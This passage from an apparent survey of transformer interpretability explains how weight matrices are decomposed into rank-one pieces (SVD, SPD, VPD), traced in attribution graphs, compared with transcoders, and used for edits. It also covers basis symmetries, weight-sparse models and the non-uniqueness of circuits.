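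However, signs may not explain the whole difference. Information Flow Routes, which doesn't use signs, scored 0.084 on the same deletion test, nearly as well as UNPACK. The sentences in that test had at most 45 tokens and the model had 12 layers, so early tokens had much less of an advantage than in the longer prompts and deeper models that Jin and colleagues used.

An exact sum of contributions may also be a poor guide to what happens when a token is replaced, since replacing it changes where heads attend. Jin and colleagues tried one signed method, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the answer's score. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.18 to 0.33 on the lookup tasks. This doesn't test sums over paths with attention frozen, because a gradient describes tiny changes and includes their effect on attention. Neither paper compares RIFT with a signed sum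 over frozen paths on the same long prompts. That comparison would show how much of rollout's failure comes from ignoring signs and weight matrices, and how much comes from adding up paths at all.

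## Splitting weight matrices into smaller parts

A path through a whole head still combines many functions. In GPT-2 small, a head can carry up to 64 independent signals from one position to another, and the path value is their total. A "previous-token head" may put 40% of its attention elsewhere, and a path through the whole head can't show why. To separate these functions, researchers split the weight matrices into sums of simpler matrices and multiply out again.

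### Paths between rank-one pieces

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a column times a row:

W = sum over c of u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v_c and writes that multiple of u_c. It therefore reads one direction and writes one direction. Suppose we split a head's W_V into pieces numbered a and its W_O into pieces numbered b. Let e be the source token's embedding and w the output token's row of W_U. The path through the head then becomes

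path value = A_ij × sum over a and b of (w · u_b)(v_b · u_a)(v_a · e)

Each term is a finer path. Apart from the attention weight, it is a chain of dot products, each measuring how well the direction one piece writes matches the direction the next one reads. If each matrix has 64 pieces, one path through a head splits into 4,096 finer ones.

The heads of the two-token model have dimension 1, so each W_OV is already a single piece. Head 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (0.5, 2), while head 2 reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 0). The dot product of head 1's write vector and head 2's read vector is 2. The path from A through both heads therefore contributes 0.9 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 1.8 to A's logit, as before.

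We can split head 1 into a piece that writes (0.5, 0) and a piece that writes (0, 2), both reading A. The first adds 0.4 to A's logit directly and has no effect on head 2. The second adds 1.6 to B's logit directly and accounts for all of the 1.8 added to A's logit through head 2. The path through the whole head had combined the effects of these two pieces.

But we could also have chosen pieces that write (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). They add up to the same matrix, yet each would now supply 0.9 of the 1.8. The algebra is exact for any split, so any reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere.

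### Pieces fixed without training

MLP layers split naturally into neurons, each with its own row of W_in and column of W_out. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that this split is better than commonly thought, and that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. If they are right, MLP layers may not need to be split into learned parts. Attention heads have no equivalent split, because an invertible matrix can mix the 64 numbers inside a head without changing the head's behavior.

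The singular value decomposition works for any matrix. It writes

W = sum over i of σ_i l_i r_iᵀ

where the l_i are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and so are the r_i. The singular values σ_i measure how strongly each piece amplifies what it reads. Standard software computes all this quickly from the weights alone, and the k largest pieces together form the closest possible approximation of rank k. For a head's W_OV in GPT-2 small, the result is at most 64 pieces, which don't depend on how the model divides W_OV between W_O and W_V.

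The requirement that directions be perpendicular can mix functions that the model keeps apart. Take a head of dimension 2 that copies whichever token it attends to, with a little leakage, so that W_OV = [1 0.1; 0.1 1]. Its singular values are 1.1 and 0.9. The table compares its singular pieces with pieces that each read one token:

| Piece | Writes when attending to A | Writes when attending to B |
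|---|---|---|
| First singular piece | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| Second singular piece | (0.45, −0.45) | (−0.45, 0.45) |
| Piece for A | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Piece for B | (0, 0) | (0.1, 1) |

Both splits add up to the same matrix. In the singular value decomposition, copying either token uses both pieces, and neither piece has an obvious meaning. In the other split, copying each token uses only one piece.

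Singular values also don't show how much the activations vary along each direction in practice. A head may strongly amplify a direction in which the residual stream hardly ever varies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore weights directions by how much the model's activations vary along them when it compares the directions that different heads read and write. A singular value decomposition also gives no more pieces than the matrix's rank, but a model can fit more functions than that into a matrix if it seldom uses them together.

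Researchers can derive the parts from theory when the task is simple enough. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied attention-only models on tasks such as repeating the second half of a pair seen earlier in the prompt. They derived a list of matrices that each perform one elementary action, such as attending to the previous position or matching the current token with something an earlier head wrote. As in a path expansion, the list has entries for every route information could have taken through earlier heads. They proved that, under their assumptions, weights that start as a combination of these matrices remain one throughout training.

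For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the list has 28 entries, and training mainly changed four. Three form an induction head, and the fourth outputs a token's memorized partner. When the researchers restricted training to these four, the model learned in much the same way. In deeper models that had to look up two pairs in a row, they also found "aiding" directions, which slightly raised accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A circuit made of whole heads would not show these directions. But the derivation relies on tokens being interchangeable, and no such list exists for ordinary text.

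### Training pieces so that few are needed

Parameter decomposition splits the weights according to how the model uses them. It assumes that a network needs only a small part of its structure for any one input, so it searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, where most of the pieces can be removed on any given input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each of its parts was a complete set of weights, as large as the model. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most, ran the model again with only the top k parts, and trained the parts to reproduce the original output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with APD. It takes too much memory, since 10,000 parts for GPT-2 small would require 1.24 trillion numbers. It works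 only if the researcher guesses a good value of k before training. And gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), addresses all three. It uses rank-one pieces of individual matrices, so a piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers. Instead of fixing k, it trains a small network for each piece to predict the piece's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. And it tests those predictions by actually weakening the pieces. Each piece is multiplied by a mask

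m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength, so the model's output must not depend on it. One loss penalizes any change in the output, while another pushes every g toward zero. A piece keeps a high importance only if weakening it does damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms in every case, including two networks on which APD had struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to a two-layer transformer trained to do induction, and to GPT-2 small on two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The paper warns that using so little text is risky. When a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into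 the unused pieces and may produce a neat circuit that the original model never had.

### Choosing the worst pieces to remove

Random weakening turned out to be too lenient a test for language models. Suppose 50 of the pieces judged unneeded each add 0.1 to one logit, and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and multiplying each by a random factor between 0 and 1 typically changes it by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5.

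Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds an optimizer that searches for such damaging combinations during training. The researchers found that without it, the search could find masks that made a decomposed model's predictions worse than random ones. VPD sets four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | How VPD pursues it |
|---|---|---|
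| Faithful to the parameters | The pieces add up to the original weights | A penalty on the squared difference, plus a leftover matrix that makes the sum exact |
| Minimal | Any one input needs few pieces | A penalty on causal importance |
| Faithful to the mechanism | Any set that includes the needed pieces gives the original output | Two losses, one with random masks and one with adversarial masks |
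| Simple | Each piece contains as little machinery as possible | Rank-one pieces, plus a penalty on pieces that many inputs need |

Both mask losses measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions agree. The leftover matrix counts as unneeded on every input, so the masks can remove it too. A single transformer now predicts the importance of all the pieces from the original model's activations at every layer.

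VPD's penalty on frequent use, which SPD lacked, addresses a weakness of the rank-one form. Two unrelated functions that never operate together can sometimes share one rank-one matrix, and the penalty on importance doesn't favor separating them. The penalty on frequent use is roughly n × log₂(1 + n) for each piece, where n is the number of tokens in a batch for which the piece is needed. One piece needed for 500 tokens adds about 4,484, while two pieces needed for 250 tokens each add about 3,986 together, so this penalty favors separating the functions. Even so, some trained pieces still seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the incoming vector pointed along the reading direction or against it.

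A perfect adversary would also be too strict. The 100 tiny effects in the example might be harmless interference whose signs change from one text to the next. In that case, it would be misleading to call all 100 pieces necessary because an adversary can pick out the 50 that happen to subtract on one text. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the optimizer use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it can exploit only flaws that recur across them. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, and the researchers suggest that this depends on which pieces someone might realistically want to remove.

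### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In May 2026 the researchers, half of them at the AI company Goodfire, published a decomposition of a language model with 67 million parameters. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 pieces. After the decomposition was trained, 9,972 pieces were still in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position, or about nine per matrix. The first layer had the most pieces in use (3,709) and the second had the fewest (848).

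The next table shows how well the model predicts text without the leftover matrix. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces included | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
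| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss barely rises with all the pieces in place, so together they make up nearly the whole model. Keeping only the needed pieces harms the model more than the small differences in loss suggest. Its loss is then 2.94, about what it was after an eighth of its training, so the 205 pieces leave out much of what it learned later. Weakening the supposedly unneeded pieces at random does less harm than removing them all, which suggests that many of them still help a little.

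In the harsher adversarial test, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces make the model confidently wrong. The researchers don't expect complete robustness, for the reason above, but they think a much better result is possible.

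Most pieces seem to have a recognizable role. In the second attention layer, one piece of the key matrix is important on the word "it", and one piece of the value matrix is important on conjunctions like "and" and "but". To compare pieces with transcoder units, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces did about as well as the units of transcoders trained in the usual way.

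A mechanism can span several matrices, so the researchers also wrote an algorithm that groups pieces that are often needed together. For example, it found a group for opening angle brackets with pieces in two attention layers. But it only compares pieces at the same token position, so it would miss the link between an induction head's queries and keys, which act at different positions.

### One behavior in several heads

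Splitting W_Q and W_K into pieces also splits every attention score. If c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces, the score that position i gives to position j is

score = sum over c and d of (x_i · v_c)(u_c · R u_d)(v_d · x_j)

again leaving out the division by √d_head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model and many others represent word order. Because of R, the same pair of pieces can attract attention to nearby tokens and not to distant ones.

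In the "A B C A" example, which has no rotation, we could use a query piece for each token and a key piece for each tag. Only three of the nine pairs would have a nonzero dot product, and at the last A, only the pair of A and "after A" would contribute.

Programmers stack the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into one large matrix, which VPD splits into pieces. A piece therefore reads a single direction from the stream but can write into the queries of several heads. In the second attention layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use, and most of them have substantial weights in more than one head. This makes 720 pairs of query and key pieces for each head.

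Previous-token attention is the clearest case. One head in that layer attends mainly to the previous token, but others do so as well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces this to one query piece and one key piece. The model needs the query piece on 97% of tokens and the key piece on nearly 100%. In several heads, the two pieces interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces changed average attention very little. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or large amount of it.

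So "the previous-token head" is partly a convenient label for a computation that most of the layer shares. The heads don't seem to be copies of each other, because the directions their OV circuits read overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Sharing the computation may let the layer carry more information from the previous token than a single head could, although the researchers describe this evidence as weak.

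The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks to direct attention to the last syntactic boundary. Different heads do this over different distances. Looking at pairs of pieces separates this behavior from the previous one, whereas a path through one of these heads would add the two together.

A third case shows that a piece can read strongly on a token without being important there. One query piece reads strongly on nearly all forms of "be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came before, as in "there is". On "she is", no matching key piece is active, so the query piece has little effect on attention. The mechanism is also rather crude, since a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

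*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference in a one-layer transformer. Interference can also affect the pieces of a split weight matrix, so a large dot product between two pieces only suggests that the model may use the connection between them. Showing that it does requires prompts on which both pieces are active, and ideally a removal experiment.

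### Tracing a prediction through the pieces

Pieces can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph that covers attention and MLP layers alike. An edge from piece s to piece t has the value

edge = (importance of s) × (activation of s) × (slope of t's activation with respect to s's)

The slope measures only the direct connection because the calculation blocks every route through other pieces. Like other gradient methods, it can miss a connection through a head whose attention is already concentrated on one position.

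Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the pieces relevant to this prediction, the researchers kept VPD's pieces fixed and trained new importances for it, again with random and adversarial masks. That left 150 pieces. One of the two strongest routes to "her" starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP layer and reaches "lost" through the last attention layer, carrying the information that the person is female. The other starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that can follow such a verb. The full model's top prediction changed to "his" when the researchers removed one attention piece on the first route.

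When the researchers left out the random and adversarial masks, only six pieces remained, almost exactly those on the two main routes:

| Probability of "her" | 150 pieces | 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only these pieces | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Other pieces weakened at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Other pieces weakened adversarially | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are sufficient only in a limited sense. Alone, they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, and they also work for "The lady lost". But the higher probability is a warning sign, because the full model gives other words 41% of the probability, and the small graph leaves out whatever supports or suppresses those words. A suitable choice of the remaining pieces then overwhelms the six. The eight-part sets in Oskin's experiment were sufficient in the same limited sense. The researchers argue that the problem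 probably affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking, because those methods rarely search for the worst case.

The larger graph, with 150 pieces, is less misleading but much harder to read, and the researchers interpreted only its main routes. It is also incomplete, as the drop to 0.443 shows. A graph for "The prince lost" had 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. The six-piece version of the prince graph predicted "his" even for the princess, so the model may default to "his" unless something marks the person as female.

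A second case involves Q-composition between pieces in different layers instead of between whole heads. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the graph has 158 pieces. The second attention layer carries information about the open bracket to "v". This information helps form a query in the third attention layer that matches opening brackets and quotation marks, and the layer retrieves more specific information about which kind is open.

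This case also shows that keeping only the selected pieces can be misleading. Removing the graph's output pieces in the second attention layer reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015 in the full model, but left it at about 1 when only the graph's pieces were running.

### How the pieces compare with transcoders

Transcoders, the trained substitutes for MLP layers, offer another way to get small interpretable units. In the first comparison, with all four MLP layers replaced at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting units, including one that counts their parameters.

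However, the comparison favored VPD because the researchers had trained it to reproduce the model's final predictions, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

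VPD and the transcoders still differed in stability. A transcoder can read the original stream or one that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original stream raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when the researchers let errors accumulate, and those trained with errors did badly on the original stream. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case, and also when the researchers replaced just one layer at a time. The transcoders seem to have partly learned to correct each other's errors, which improves the predictions but isn't something the original model does.

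Transcoders and VPD also respond differently to extra capacity. A larger transcoder tends to replace one general unit with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. In the extreme case, a method could use a separate piece for every training text, mark only that piece as needed on that text, and reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything. VPD's masks prevent this because they may switch on the pieces for all the other texts at any time, which would ruin the output.

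The experiments support this argument. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whether it had 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times the original number available (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). The number of transcoder units in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available. In a small transcoder, 57% of the units had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, while 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest run.

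VPD gives less consistent results than transcoders when training is repeated from a different random start. If we match each VPD piece with its closest counterpart in the other run, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. The average is 0.81 for transcoders with the usual training and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. VPD pieces score only 0.28 when both directions are taken together, although untrained pieces score 0.01. The researchers suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to split a model. If so, a label such as "the piece for emoticons" applies to a piece in one usable split, and another run might divide the same function differently.

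### Editing a model through one piece

If a piece does what its label describes, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers tested this on a piece in the third MLP layer that the model depends on after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the piece's writing direction with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". The edit raised the probability of "o" in the right places and needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition.

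They compared it with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model had several pieces devoted to them. The experiment shows that a piece can be used to control a behavior, but not that most behaviors have such a piece.

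In a later case study, a Goodfire researcher used the same decomposition to make the model unable to predict German. The researcher first retrained the strengths of 16 pieces related to German, using German text to remove that ability and English text to preserve the model's English. This also made the model worse at French, Spanish and Italian, which the researcher had forgotten to protect. Judging by their labels, this happened because most of the 16 pieces concerned foreign languages in general and only one concerned German alone.

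Retraining only the strength of that piece, a single number, worked better. It took about four German tokens to reduce German predictions to chance level while raising the English loss by less than 0.1, compared with 32 tokens for LoRA. The most effective change reversed the piece's sign. Performance on French and Spanish barely changed, but performance on Italian fell, and a closer look suggested that the piece was not specific to German. A LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix still greatly reduced performance on the other languages, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the result.

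The count of four tokens understates how much German text the method used, because the decomposition and the labels had already drawn on plenty of it. The stronger evidence is that the researcher used the labels to diagnose an unwanted side effect and mostly remove it. The researcher did not compare the edit with edits based on transcoders or sparse autoencoders, so the advantage may not be specific to parameter decomposition.

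### Moving to larger models

The model in these experiments is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Qwen-3-8b has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the model in the May experiment. Training uses 2 billion tokens and aims for an average of 32 active pieces, out of 24,576 for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the other two models.

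Larger models make the adversarial test harder and more compute-intensive. The VPD paper predicts that deeper models will need more search steps during training, and a larger network to predict which pieces matter. It also proposes decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text, which would take less compute. That would bring back the risk seen with the two sports sentences, because the less text a decomposition has to explain, the more easily it can do so with a circuit that the model doesn't use.

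## What credit to individual weights can and cannot show

Parameter decomposition gives credit to pieces of matrices that training has chosen. A more direct approach would give credit to the individual numbers in the matrices. In the one-layer version of the two-token model, the path from A through head 1 to B's logit is a product of four weights and one attention weight:

1.6 = 1 (W_E) × 1 (W_V) × 0.8 (attention) × 2 (W_O) × 1 (W_U)

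Path expansion shows that this path added 1.6 to B's logit on this prompt, but not that any one of the four weights is responsible for all of that 1.6 or a particular part of it.

### Dividing a product among its factors

A common score for a weight is its value times its gradient. The W_O entry is 2 and its gradient is 0.8, so its score is 1.6. The W_V entry is 1 and its gradient is 1.6, so its score is also 1.6. Each of the four weights gets the full 1.6, so the scores sum to 6.4.

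Removing a weight gives the same result, because setting any one of the four to zero removes the whole path. The effects of smaller changes don't add up either. Halving one weight reduces the path's contribution by 0.8, but halving all four reduces it by 1.5, not 3.2.

Dividing the 6.4 by four would correct the total for this path but not for the whole model. The direct path adds 1 to B's logit through only two weights, so its scores sum to 2. The scores of all the weights then sum to 8.4, while the logit is only 2.6. In the two-layer version, a path through both heads has six weights and is counted six times. A sum over all weights therefore counts long paths more times than short ones.

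Other rules make the shares of one path add up to 1.6, but they disagree about who gets what:

| Rule | W_E | W_V | Attention | W_O | W_U | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Equal shares | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Shares in proportion to logarithms | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | 2.36 | 0 | 1.6 |

Equal shares depend on how we factor the head. If we store W_OV as one matrix, there are four factors instead of five, and every share rises to 0.4. The logarithmic rule assigns zero credit to a weight of 1, although setting that weight to zero would make the path contribute nothing.

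Credit to individual weights adds up within a single matrix. With attention frozen, a path passes through a given head's W_V at most once, so the logits are linear in that matrix, and the gradient-times-value scores of its entries sum to the total value of the paths through it. We can therefore assign each entry a share of the signal through W_V, but the shares depend on the basis in which we write the matrix.

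### The same head written with different numbers

Multiply W_V by 10 and divide W_O by 10. The head's output is the same on every prompt, but the two entries on the path change places in any ranking by size or by gradient:

| | W_V entry | W_O entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 1 | 2 |
| Original gradient | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Value after rescaling | 10 | 0.2 |
| Gradient after rescaling | 0.16 | 8 |

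(The logarithmic shares change too, from 0 and 2.36 to 7.84 and −5.48.)

This matters in practice because engineers use gradients to decide which heads to remove from a model. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of heads at all. Let a and b be the squared sizes of the gradients for a head's two matrices. If we rescale the matrices in opposite directions by a factor c, the head's squared score becomes

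ac² + b/c²

This has no upper limit, so we can raise one head after another until they are in any order we like, without changing the model's output.

Kim then rescaled real models. In the median of 66 tests on the attention layers of language classifiers, one of the top three heads was still in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a model that judges whether a review is positive, once using the original ranking and once using the ranking after rescaling. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads. The model scored 50.9%, about chance, when pruned by the original ranking and 94.8% when pruned by the ranking after rescaling.

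Kim chose these rescalings deliberately, and the public models in the study were only slightly unbalanced before rescaling. But even mild rescalings changed which heads ranked highest. Three alternatives gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests: measuring the effect of removing a head, balancing the two matrices before taking gradients, and multiplying the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient. Kim notes that despite this agreement, the heads a balanced ranking selects can still be the wrong ones to remove.

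Rescaling is the simplest case of the freedom described in the first section, which lets us replace W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹ for any invertible M. The two changes cancel in the product:

(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O (M⁻¹ M) W_V = W_O W_V

For the attention scores, let N be another invertible matrix. Replace W_K by N W_K and W_Q by (N⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q. Then

((N⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (N W_K) = W_Qᵀ N⁻¹ N W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

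Both products survive, so the head attends to the same places and writes the same things.

Rescaling doesn't change gradient-times-value scores, but this kind of mixing does. Take a head of dimension 2 that copies whichever token it attends to, with W_V and W_O both equal to the identity. When it attends to B, it adds nothing to A's logit, and every weight's score for A is 0. Now let M = [1 1; 0 1], so that W_V becomes [1 1; 0 1] and W_O becomes [1 −1; 0 1]. The head still adds nothing to A's logit, but one entry of W_V now scores 1 and another scores −1, so the two entries appear to make opposing contributions to it.

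The residual stream can be mixed too. As Elhage and colleagues point out, it has no privileged basis. We can apply a rotation R to everything that components write and undo it in everything they read:

(W_U R⁻¹)(R W_OV R⁻¹)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E

Without normalization, any invertible R would work. By contrast, we can reorder neurons but generally can't mix them, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. We can also rescale a ReLU neuron by a positive number, since doubling its input doubles its output.

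| Quantity | After a change of basis inside a head | After a rotation of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O | Changes | Changes |
| Entry of W_OV or W_QK | Same | Changes |
| Eigenvalues of W_OV, composition scores | Same | Same |
| Entry of W_U W_OV W_E or W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | Same | Same |
| Virtual weight between two neurons | Same | Same |
| Path value | Same | Same |

The entries that stay the same under both changes have a fixed token or neuron at each end. This is a good reason to multiply matrices out to the vocabulary before reading them.

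Under mild conditions, an attention layer has no further freedom. By an earlier theorem, two layers whose outputs agree on all inputs must have the same heads, up to their order and to invertible matrices like M and N. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to models that put a position-dependent rotation between W_Q and W_K, where N has to commute with that rotation. For a 64-dimensional head, this cuts the freedom in N from 4,096 numbers to 64, while the freedom in M stays at 4,096.

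These freedoms have few dimensions. In GPT-2 small, M and N contain about 1.2 million numbers across all 144 heads, equal to 1% of the parameter count, but they are enough to make each entry of the four attention matrices arbitrary.

Training may have selected a model's particular weights for a reason, but they also depend on their random starting values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) studies an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. In its example of two matrices multiplied together, certain differences between the matrices' squared sizes never change. If head 1 obeyed the same rule, the squared size of W_O minus that of W_V would stay at 3.25 throughout training. After the rescaling by 10, the difference is −99.96, so training could never turn one version into the other. Which version we find, and therefore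 the size of each entry, would depend on the starting values.

### Models with mostly zero weights

Individual weights are much more informative in a model where nearly all of them are zero. In the copying example, the two identity matrices have four nonzero entries in total, and the mixed versions have six. If training permits only a few nonzero weights, it rules out almost every mixture. Reordering and rescaling remain possible because they don't add nonzero weights. The presence of a connection is then meaningful, but its size still isn't, because rescaling can change it.

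In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could handle each of 20 simple tasks, fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

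One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that records whether it is single or double. The first neuron's output determines where a later attention head attends, and the head copies the second neuron's output. With so few connections, a person can check every weight involved.

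The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without any examples of the task. They doubt this for a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, whose main parts have 283 connections. But they used that circuit to predict a failure. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

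Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. They don't expect such models ever to match frontier models in ability. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model together with maps that convert between its activations and those of a dense model. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model shifted the dense model's choice of closing mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

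### Testing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights have a short description that holds for all of the model's text. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers and put each through the same procedure:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change the most.
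2. Give these passages to a language model, which proposes up to 100 conditions in the form of short Python functions.
3. Run the model with the weight switched on only where a condition holds. This has to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight.
4. Switch the weight on only where the condition fails. This may undo at most 25%.
5. Repeat the test on text that the language model never saw.

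A condition must hold for no more than half of all tokens, because one that always held would pass trivially. The strictest count includes only weights whose average score over ten further samples of text passed reliably.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
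| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the first model, from Gao and colleagues, one weight matters only on the words "import" and "from". One neuron responds to numbers, and its nine input weights separate into cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would omit.

The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it grows as the test gets stricter. The exact rates are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The conditions also describe only nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning or to distant text would fail the test.

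Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of all parameters have one, but they count the zeros, whose explanation is that they do nothing. They say their method identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. An entry of W_in depends on the basis of the stream, so in a dense model it may be the wrong unit to describe. The low rates for dense models therefore don't mean that those models can't be explained.

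### Several circuits for one behavior

Even with a fixed basis, the weights or connections that someone finds may not be the only ones that could explain a behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for several circuits that complete the Mary and John sentence. They trained a mask over the connections between components, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first circuit.

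Both circuits worked perfectly with every other connection set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

The circuits found in 20 searches shared only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit. On their own, these 11 gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Removing three of them from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52%, about the level of guessing. So the task seems to have a small common core, and most of the other 900 or so connections in a typical circuit are interchangeable.

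Chen and colleagues reject even this weaker conclusion. They divided the sentences by the order of the names and found sparse circuits for each type that avoid all three connections. This suggests that the core is a feature of the mixture of two sentence types, not of either type alone. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the circuits found for variants of one task overlap little and don't work well on the other variants.

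The three core connections form a single path, from the embedding through the first MLP layer and the values of one late head to the logits. Alone, this path picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head, which *Copy Suppression* examined, lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. That suggests an explanation for the path's accuracy, though Chen and colleagues don't test it. Nothing in the path feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend evenly to every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-connection circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

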